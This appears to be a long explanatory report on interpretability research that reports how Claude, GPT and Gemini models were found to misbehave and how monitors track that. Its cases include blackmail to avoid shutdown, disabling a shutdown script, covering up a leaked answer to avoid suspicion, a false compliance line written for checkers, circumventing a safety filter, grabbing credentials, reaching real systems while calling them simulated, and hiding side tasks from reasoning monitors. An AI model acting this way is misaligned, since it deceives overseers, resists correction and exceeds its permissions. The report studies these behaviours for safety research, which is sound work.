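Anthropic had already tested whether models can report on their own activations. In experiments first published in October 2025, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's residual stream and asked the model about its internal state (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). Because the researcher knows which concept was inserted, they can check the model's report against it. Conversation alone can't settle whether a model has access to its activations, since the model may be making up a plausible answer.

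Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 flagged the inserted concept in about 20% of trials, and less capable models did much worse, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*. Lindsey found it more interesting that a model noticed an insertion at all than that it could name the concept. Adding "lightning" to the stream makes the word "lightning" more likely almost by definition, but there is no obvious reason it should make a model say it has detected something unusual.

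Researchers who repeated the experiment in large open models found that a model could often detect that something had happened without being able to identify it, and that it tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar in Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that a thought might have been implanted, and wrote the start of its reply so that it claimed to have detected one. With nothing inserted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which the J-lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. When the researchers added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" to the question, the model named that concept in most trials. Because the model would have named something anyway, this experiment is better evidence about where the name comes from than about whether the model notices an insertion.

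They also found attention heads that seem to carry the information. When they switched off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that most selectively copied J-space content between tokens, the model reported the inserted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce the rate.

### Swapping an unspoken step

To test whether the model uses J-lens directions to reason, as well as to prepare what it is about to report, the researchers gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the J-lens in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

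Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" vector already contained a little of "8" and so the swap changed the answer directly.

The researchers repeated the earlier split, this time with probes for the unspoken concept. In one case, the model had to infer China from the prompt, and they replaced China with France. The table compares these results with those for naming a chosen item.

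| Directions swapped | New item in the top five answers | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part of these probes accounted for roughly 10–15% of their variance. The effect of the rest fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed, so most of that effect also seems to pass through the J-space.

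One vector can also feed several computations. When prompts named France and asked for its capital, language or continent, the same swap from France to China changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. At normal strength, such swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words, and in 76 of 192 overall. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

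### Removing the J-space

The researchers tested what the model can do without the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the words the model was about to say, so that they wouldn't simply block its answers.

With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment and finding an answer in a passage hardly changed. Performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the J-space's function.

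People can't always predict which tasks will be easy and which will be hard, but one Spanish passage shows the difference clearly. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Sonnet 4.5 said the passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The character counts that Claude uses to break lines behave similarly. While the model was only continuing a passage, no counts appeared in the J-lens, and swapping them didn't change where the line ended. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A blank J-lens readout is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a piece of information or isn't using it.

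Gurnee and colleagues also used training to test the link between what a model is ready to say and what it does. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an AI agent had planted a software bug and was about to report on its work. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the model before this training.

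### Suppressing "this is fake"

The J-lens gave a second view of the blackmail scenario, in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive with a secret affair plans to shut it down. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written a word, the lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

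The researchers collected 28 words and word fragments of this last kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and removed their J-lens vectors throughout the prompt and the reply. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%, up from 0 of 180.

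In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever the situation. Its refusals therefore didn't depend only on suspecting a test, but the original score of zero overstated its safety. The 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in real use, because removing 28 directions also puts it in an abnormal state.

The lens has limits as a monitor. It can show only concepts that fit in one token, so "blackmail" showed up as "black", although the researchers have built a version for longer words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense to human readers. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful behaviour the model has practised enough might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

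### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to a theory of human cognition that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes so that the person can report it, reason with it or act on it.

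The J-space has some of these features. It is small, accounting for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the J-space at a time. The J-space also seems to broadcast its contents, since MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

Anthropic published invited responses alongside the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication on an open model of some of the paper's findings.

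Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, called the work a landmark. In their first draft, they objected that the researchers hadn't shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic then added an experiment that blended the embeddings of two countries. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model they settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences from a brain, where feedback loops keep the workspace active. A transformer only passes information forward through its layers, although it can feed its own words back in as new input.

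Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two other researchers who study possible consciousness in AI accept that some of the model's representations have a special role. They are less sure that these form one connected system. A set of unrelated directions could each influence the model in its own way, and the J-lens would still group them together because it selects directions by their influence on the model's words. For the same reason, the unusually wide effects of J-lens vectors are weaker evidence than they first appear. Butlin and colleagues also note that the theory involves separate specialised modules, which the paper doesn't show the model has. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the resemblance is mainly in what the J-space does and only partly in how it is built.

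### Access and experience

Headlines claimed that Anthropic had found consciousness, according to *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical explainer published a week after the paper. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of the word. Access consciousness means that information is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Phenomenal consciousness means there is something it is like to be in a state, as there is for a person in pain.

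The swaps and removals are evidence about access. Whether they are also evidence about experience depends on a dispute that no experiment on Claude has settled. Dehaene and Naccache expect the apparent mystery of experience to disappear once scientists understand access well enough. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from mechanistic interpretability, but remain highly uncertain about experience. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic states that none of the findings show whether Claude feels anything.

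One experiment bears on how to interpret a model's descriptions of itself. When researchers removed part of the J-space while Claude models described their stream of consciousness, the text stayed fluent but became flat and mechanical. Disturbances of the same size elsewhere in the activations had little effect. But removing part of the J-space also flattened the models' descriptions of someone waiting by the phone for dreaded news, so the J-space seems to support the language of experience whoever the text is about.

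## What the methods have found in safety tests and incidents

Researchers can measure how well a tool finds hidden goals only if someone already knows the goal. In an auditing game, one team therefore trains a model to pursue an objective without revealing it, and investigators with different kinds of access to the model try to identify the objective. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Anthropic now tests new models with a technique it credits to that paper, in which the model writes as someone other than the assistant.

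AI agents can also do the investigating. The agent that looked for Claude Haiku 3.5's hidden motive did better with an NLA than without one, but it still failed in most attempts. White-box tools don't always outperform other methods, as the activation oracles' mixed results showed. Researchers planted all these secrets deliberately, and a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that ordinary training produces by accident.

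Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a commercial model should find, and most auditing agents examine only the model's behaviour. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of users in 2026. To audit the model, the company wrote 1,150 instructions for scenarios that might lead it to misbehave. Two AI investigators, one of them Mythos Preview, each acted out every scenario with the model and scored the results.

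Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless shortcuts on coding tasks, such as searching for passwords they hadn't been given. The audits didn't show how serious this was, because they were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers. Anthropic learned how far the behaviour could go from its own staff's use of the model, and the interpretability team examined it afterwards.

White-box tools found some problems during training. Anthropic picked out SAE features for concepts such as deception and cheating, then regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which one of these features was unusually strong. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deceit, and people read the worst of the rest. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model emptied some files it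 had been asked to delete. The model did this because a bug in the exercise had left it without a deletion tool. Finding the bug was useful whether or not "guilt" was the right name for the feature. Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way but never trained the model directly on the feature strengths. Doing so could have made the features less reliable as a warning.

### Recognising a test

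Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. Researchers can set aside transcripts in which the model writes "this looks like a test", but it might recognize a test without writing anything about it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes what was, as far as the company knew, the first white-box audit of a leading model before its release. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare an early training snapshot with the finished model on scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. Several of the features that had strengthened most were related to fake or machine-generated content. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's responses couldn't account for the change.

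A second method exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model, Sonnet 4, when choosing each word:

amplified logit = new logit + α (new logit − old logit)

If a word's logit is 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, setting α to 1 raises it to 4. Sonnet 4.5 treated one scenario as real, but the amplified version called it a test. This suggests that some recognition of the test was already affecting the model's word choices, but too weakly to appear in the text.

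The researchers then suppressed 14 directions that might represent this recognition, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table gives the results for single-reply tests.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with a direction suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
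|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Suppressing the most effective direction removed most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Sonnet 4 on the first test, but very little of it on the second. Most directions had smaller effects, and suppressing ten random features of the same size produced no misconduct on the first test. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested, though how much varied widely between tests. The J-lens experiment on the blackmail scenario, which removed words such as "fictional", also suggests that some good behaviour depended on this recognition.

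One transcript shows why it is hard to draw a firmer conclusion. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete some incriminating files, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed one direction, it deleted them. Unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the original refusal. But the steered model also didn't discuss its decision, which was unusual for it, so steering may have damaged its reasoning instead. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical concepts, though nothing in the prompts or feature descriptions suggested this. The misconduct mostly consisted of following harmful instructions, and the researchers saw no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers.

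### Awareness that stays out of the text

Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, an early form of its NLAs, to measure Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness of being tested. The researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then ran the verbalizer on the activations just before each reply. A language model checked the resulting descriptions for signs such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

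In 83.0% of the model's turns, neither the descriptions nor the text showed awareness of a test. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unspoken. Because each conversation has several turns, a higher share of conversations, about 29%, included some unspoken awareness. In one such conversation, the model played a cooking assistant told to slip in advertisements without telling the user. Its replies treated the situation as real, but the verbalizer produced "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity".

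As a check, the researchers ran the verbalizer on about 2,700 turns from staff coding sessions and found signs of test awareness in seven, or 0.3%, so it doesn't produce such signs everywhere. But the coding sessions differed from the audits in subject as well as being real, and Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations. A linear probe for test awareness was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. Neither method can be checked against a known right answer, so the 29% is a rough estimate.

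Anthropic also suppressed three directions in an early version of the model that represented being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Overall misconduct rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it, but stayed below the normal rates of the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic now runs this kind of test routinely. Before staff could use Mythos Preview as a coding agent, the company spent 24 hours on safety checks that included testing a version with test awareness suppressed.

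These results are reassuring about the behaviours the audits cover, but they can't be used to predict what the model would do in situations the audits fail to reproduce, which is where the reckless shortcuts appeared.

### Warnings that work in both directions

In one coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview needed a credential to finish a task and searched another program's memory for it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active throughout much of the session and peaked when the model suggested the most invasive step. Suppressing this feature should make the model more aggressive if the feature acts as a warning, but safer if it represents the plan itself.

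Suppressing the feature reduced the search for credentials, and the model tried to finish the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other scenarios, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, and stronger amplification led to refusals.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and something bad about it. Strengthening it slightly would then activate the concept of the action, while strengthening it a lot would trigger a refusal. The steering results are good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but this explanation is more tentative. The team's other support for it is a slight similarity between the feature's direction and those for emotions such as disgust and rage (a cosine similarity of 0.13). A developer can't tell from the label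 "unsafe code" whether turning the feature up or down will make a model safer.

Steering Mythos Preview with emotion vectors gave a more surprising result. The researchers took real transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript off just before that step and let the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, steering towards "calm" had reduced both blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. The likely reason is that steering towards positive emotions made Mythos Preview less likely to stop and think before acting, and in these transcripts, stopping to think usually prevented the damage. Steering towards "cautious" or "perfectionist" also led to more thinking and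 less destruction. A developer who had made Mythos Preview calmer because of the Sonnet 4.5 results could have made destructive actions more common.

The tools were less helpful in explaining where the behaviour came from. A feature's effect often changed during training, so the researchers couldn't trace changes in behaviour to particular features. In some cases, they found the cause by searching the training data for phrases and commands from the transcript, which doesn't require interpretability tools.

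### An answer that would look suspicious

The same system card describes an early version of the model covering up a mistake. Its instructions prohibited reading certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, the model ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that answer without mentioning the leak, and gave a wider margin of error than it needed so that the result wouldn't look too good.

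The verbalizer's description at that point included the words "Avoid suspicion" and the thought that giving the exact answer from a leak would give the model away. SAE features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were also active. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the original search, which fits with the search being an accident.

The model had already written that its margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so a person reading the transcript could have discovered the cover-up without any white-box tool, and the verbalizer may have worked out its description from the same words. The agreement between two tools still makes it more likely that the model was representing suspicion and concealment. The researchers didn't report steering with these features in this case, so the evidence doesn't establish that the concern caused the wider margin.

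In another case, a task forbade macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used them anyway and added a line that had no function in the program but stated that it hadn't used them. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer described the line as a marker "to signal to potential checkers" and as a possible attempt to cheat detection. This description adds something the model hadn't written, although a suspicious reader might have guessed it from the false statement. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts of a grader affected what the model did.

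The two kinds of tool can also give conflicting results. In a third case, the model deleted a test file after breaking it, and the verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens. The SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the mentions recurred so often, and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned the missing feature. That is plausible, but the prompt had told the model what it would be rewarded for, so the mentions of grading could also have come from there.

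An active policy-violation feature doesn't show whether the model regards its own action as wrong. In a fourth case, a safety filter blocked a command, and the model planned a way around it. Features for policy violation, evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic thinks the features tracked the fact that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong.

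### The September 2026 incident assessment

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems during security exercises they had been told were simulated. Much of the assessment concerns what the models believed. In July, Anthropic had reported that Claude seemed to think the systems were part of the exercise, because its written reasoning regularly described them that way. By September, Anthropic considered that statement too strong.

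Most of the evidence for the change came from black-box experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case. When separate copies of the model judged each piece of evidence on its own, they attributed 79% of it to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. The researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged this possibility more often but didn't significantly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet made the model drop its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

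Interpretability tools gave two further hints. Anthropic ran an NLA on the 234 actions for which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text raised the question. The second hint came from the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary text. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

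Both results suggest that the model was less certain than it sounded, but the evidence is weak. The difference in hedging is only 3.4 percentage points. Anthropic gives no comparable control for the 19% figure, and NLAs are known to invent details. The company calls the findings inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive.

It also searched for signs that the model was rationalising, or inventing reasons to continue. Of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told researchers that its actions were harmless, the NLA repeatedly described rationalisation in 103 (4%). Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA's phrase "building a justification for continuing" might simply describe the text.

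A second model, used only for research, gave a slightly better comparison. It often told researchers that it would leave real systems alone, then carried on, usually by arguing that these ones were simulated. The rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers where it carried on, and in none of those where it accepted that the systems were real and stopped. But if the signal appears in only about 5% of answers, a small comparison group could easily contain none by chance.

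Anthropic had written more confidently in the Mythos 5 system card, published in June, that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. In September, the company wrote that it still trusted a model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Interpretability results depend more on technical choices and can be read in more ways. In this investigation, they supported a conclusion that the black-box experiments had already made likely.

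### Why written reasoning may not be enough

Developers have relied on monitors that read what a reasoning model writes before it answers. That written reasoning is becoming harder to trust. If a model can do more of its reasoning in its activations, or leave revealing thoughts out of what it writes, less of its reasoning is visible to the monitors.

Anthropic's checks on Mythos Preview found that an early snapshot was much better than its predecessors at reasoning in a single pass through the network, without writing anything down. The company said this makes hidden strategic thinking more plausible. In another test, researchers told Mythos Preview to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. It succeeded 4–5% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 could reason at length, it mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt,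 while Mythos Preview's reasoning stayed on the main task.

Natural20's *Anthropic used the forbidden technique to train Mythos* cites the system card's finding that when Mythos Preview continued behaviour that compromised research, its outputs failed to match its written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic disclosed that a training incident could have unintentionally affected how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their reasoning.

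OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports a similar trend, with Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, and that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that does more of the computation internally. The system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

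When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. These tests don't show whether it tends to do so without instruction. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That comparison is hard to interpret if the monitor reads the reasoning, because a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving better. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, argues that several of OpenAI's reassurances are unjustified, including its claims about hidden messages. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading their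 reasoning.

### Monitors that read activations

The September incidents show that a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But without the reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the incident in the research model's transcript, where the model noticed the harm and wrote about it.

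A probe reads a model's activations, so a misleading explanation in the text may be less likely to cause an error. Anthropic also ran its probe-based security classifiers on the three incidents it had studied in depth, scoring only the models' actions and not their instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But the classifiers detect any hacking, including the hacking the exercise asked for, and they flag so much that Anthropic leaves them off during security tests. The result therefore shows that the probes can detect an attack, but not that they can detect when a model has gone beyond its instructions.

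Anthropic's assessment gives neither a false-alarm rate for these classifiers on ordinary use nor a running cost. OpenAI describes the computing power needed to monitor all of Astra's tool use only as "significant", and that monitoring includes the written reasoning. Kramár and colleagues published error rates for their Gemini probes and reported a cost far below that of checking each prompt with a language model. But those probes look for harmful requests from users, and researchers can collect thousands of labelled examples of these. Developers have far fewer confirmed examples of a model deceiving them on its own initiative, so they have much less material for training a probe to detect such deception or for measuring how often the probe fails.

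## Full reverse engineering or practical tools: the dispute over the field's aim

A probe for deception needs confirmed examples of deception, and developers have few. A complete account of how a model works would remove that need. Researchers could use it to check whether any part of the model would produce deceptive behaviour, even on prompts nobody had tried. For years, producing such an account was the field's great ambition. By December 2026, two of its best-known teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had moved away from that goal, which other researchers think was a mistake.

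### The case for complete understanding

Full reverse engineering means splitting a network into components, describing exactly what each one computes, and confirming the description by intervening on the components. According to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, this is expected to let researchers predict how a model will act in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. In 2023 the field was still far from this goal. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described Anthropic's work on superposition as laying a foundation and said the problem of scaling up to large models was still to come.

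In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that interpretability matters for safety because behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception. A deceptive model would behave well when watched. He says the same problem keeps the debate about AI risk stuck. Nobody can catch a model thinking deceitfully, so both sides rely on theoretical arguments, which some people find convincing and others laughable. Developers also have to discover jailbreaks one at a time, whereas a clear view of the model's internals might let them block jailbreaks as a class.

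Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably catch a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

That goal is more modest than full reverse engineering, since a tool can detect most problems without explaining the whole model, but it can't rule out the rest. Elsewhere, though, the essay describes a scan that would "fully reveal" a model's inner workings, and the field was still far from that. Amodei wrote that researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. On those figures, they would have found around 3%.

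Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends full reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao compares it to using a debugger, which shows a program's state directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once, whereas printing out a few values at a time gives a confusing and sometimes misleading picture. Knowing the mechanism would help most where two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming (secretly working towards its own goal) or might only have made a mistake.

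Gao also argues that future systems may look very different from current ones, so developers need some idea of when a safety method will stop working. They have that if they know why the method works, but not if they just changed settings until the problem went away. Gao thinks many practical methods will certainly fail at some point, and that the people using them are hoping they last long enough.

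Gao argues that researchers pursuing ambitious goals can tell whether they are succeeding, though critics often say they can't, and suggests two kinds of test. In one, researchers write a description of when a feature is active, replace its real activations with ones predicted from the description, and measure how much worse the model gets. The other, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the difference shouldn't matter. If the explanation is right, the model should do as well as before. Researchers use weaker tests because every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones they can devise. Gao blames incentives for some of the slow progress, because a paper that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an earlier paper that passed an easier one.

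The best evidence for Gao's optimism is that circuits have become much smaller. The John-and-Mary circuit of 2022 has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. In weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can account for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained the weight-sparse models specially to be easy to interpret. Neurons picked at random from these models are also much harder to interpret than the neurons in the published circuits.

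Gao hopes to reach a fully interpretable GPT-1, then use the lessons to build an interpretable GPT-2. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, so even success would leave a huge gap to current systems. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

### Start with a safety problem

In the same month, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for a different approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team asks researchers to begin with a problem they would need to solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress on that problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or steering the model, and invent something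 new only if those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would show whether the findings are useful.

The team's main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made some misconduct reappear. The goal is to learn how to evaluate future models that recognise tests, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best available stand-ins for them. The most effective direction for suppressing this awareness came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better despite years of work on SAEs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue that research should be judged by concrete tasks.

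Anthropic's researchers managed this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, which is the team's point. Because of that incomplete understanding, they also could not rule out that some directions carried ethical concepts as well. DeepMind's researchers call checking for this a core difficulty, although they doubt that such a mixture explains the Sonnet result.

In another example, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems in a command-line environment, and the researchers told it that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was in the same environment, and sometimes did so even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow,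 although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Palisade, another research group, later found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisting even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies without saying so. Even the auditing game for hidden objectives, which the team admires, had a similar weakness. The investigators could search training data that included a few obviously suspicious documents, and some of the winning solutions were essentially clever searches of that data. The training data of a model with a real hidden goal might contain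 no such documents.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this arrangement favours the wrong research. White-box methods need more resources than black-box methods but still have to outperform them. Projects survive if they improve a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterwards. DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding directly. For instance, a researcher who claims to know why a model is acting deceptively should be able to name a minimal change to the prompt that will stop the deception.

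This works well for explanations of particular behaviour but helps less with basic research whose uses nobody can foresee. A commenter on the DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world, and to pursue only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. DeepMind's researchers disagree among themselves about how much undirected science the field needs. They want some of it and describe full reverse engineering as one bet among several, but they say the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem.

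### A long tail of small rules

Nanda was already pessimistic about full understanding before the post. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". A footnote in the post gives one reason. In the team's experience, a network has some clear structure that explains the main drivers of its behaviour, plus a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also contribute to its performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the clear structure, while the team sees little progress on the tail and is willing to leave it unexplained.

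SAEs provide some evidence for the tail. When researchers make an SAE larger, it picks up concepts that a smaller one had left in its reconstruction error, so the error isn't just noise. The team doesn't base its change of direction on this argument, but the argument matters a great deal for anyone who wants to prove a model safe. If an explanation correctly predicted a model's behaviour on 99.9% of a million prompts, that would be extraordinary by present standards. It would still leave 1,000 prompts unexplained, and a single one of those could trigger a backdoor.

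One commenter on Gao's post goes further, arguing that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the detail relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides the answer. Backup heads, which take over when researchers remove the usual ones, show that this can happen. A less certain answer might be good enough, but the commenter sees little reason to call a project that accepts one "ambitious" rather than "pragmatic".

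Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiskes made a broader version of the argument earlier in 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They regard large models as complex systems whose behaviour can't be reduced to a short account of how the parts interact. They would rather study a model's representations from the top down. If they are right, better tools won't give researchers a complete explanation short enough for a person to use, because none exists.

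The best reply so far is Goodfire's recent work on neurons. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are tangled, and that the outlook for the field may be far better than he had feared. The harder test Tigges and colleagues ran on their neuron descriptions closely resembles Gao's first test. The descriptions scored far above zero on a modern model that nobody had trained to be readable.

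That result covers only individual neurons, though, and labels for all of them still wouldn't explain how they combine. Cammarata's answer is to run experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing most of the work. That could produce a complete account that no person could read in full. Such an account would meet some definitions of full understanding but not the commenter's, because people would be relying on another AI system to find out what it contained. The evidence so far supports the view that much of a network has readable parts, but gives much less support to the hope that a person could use those parts to rule anything out.

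### Anthropic changes its priorities

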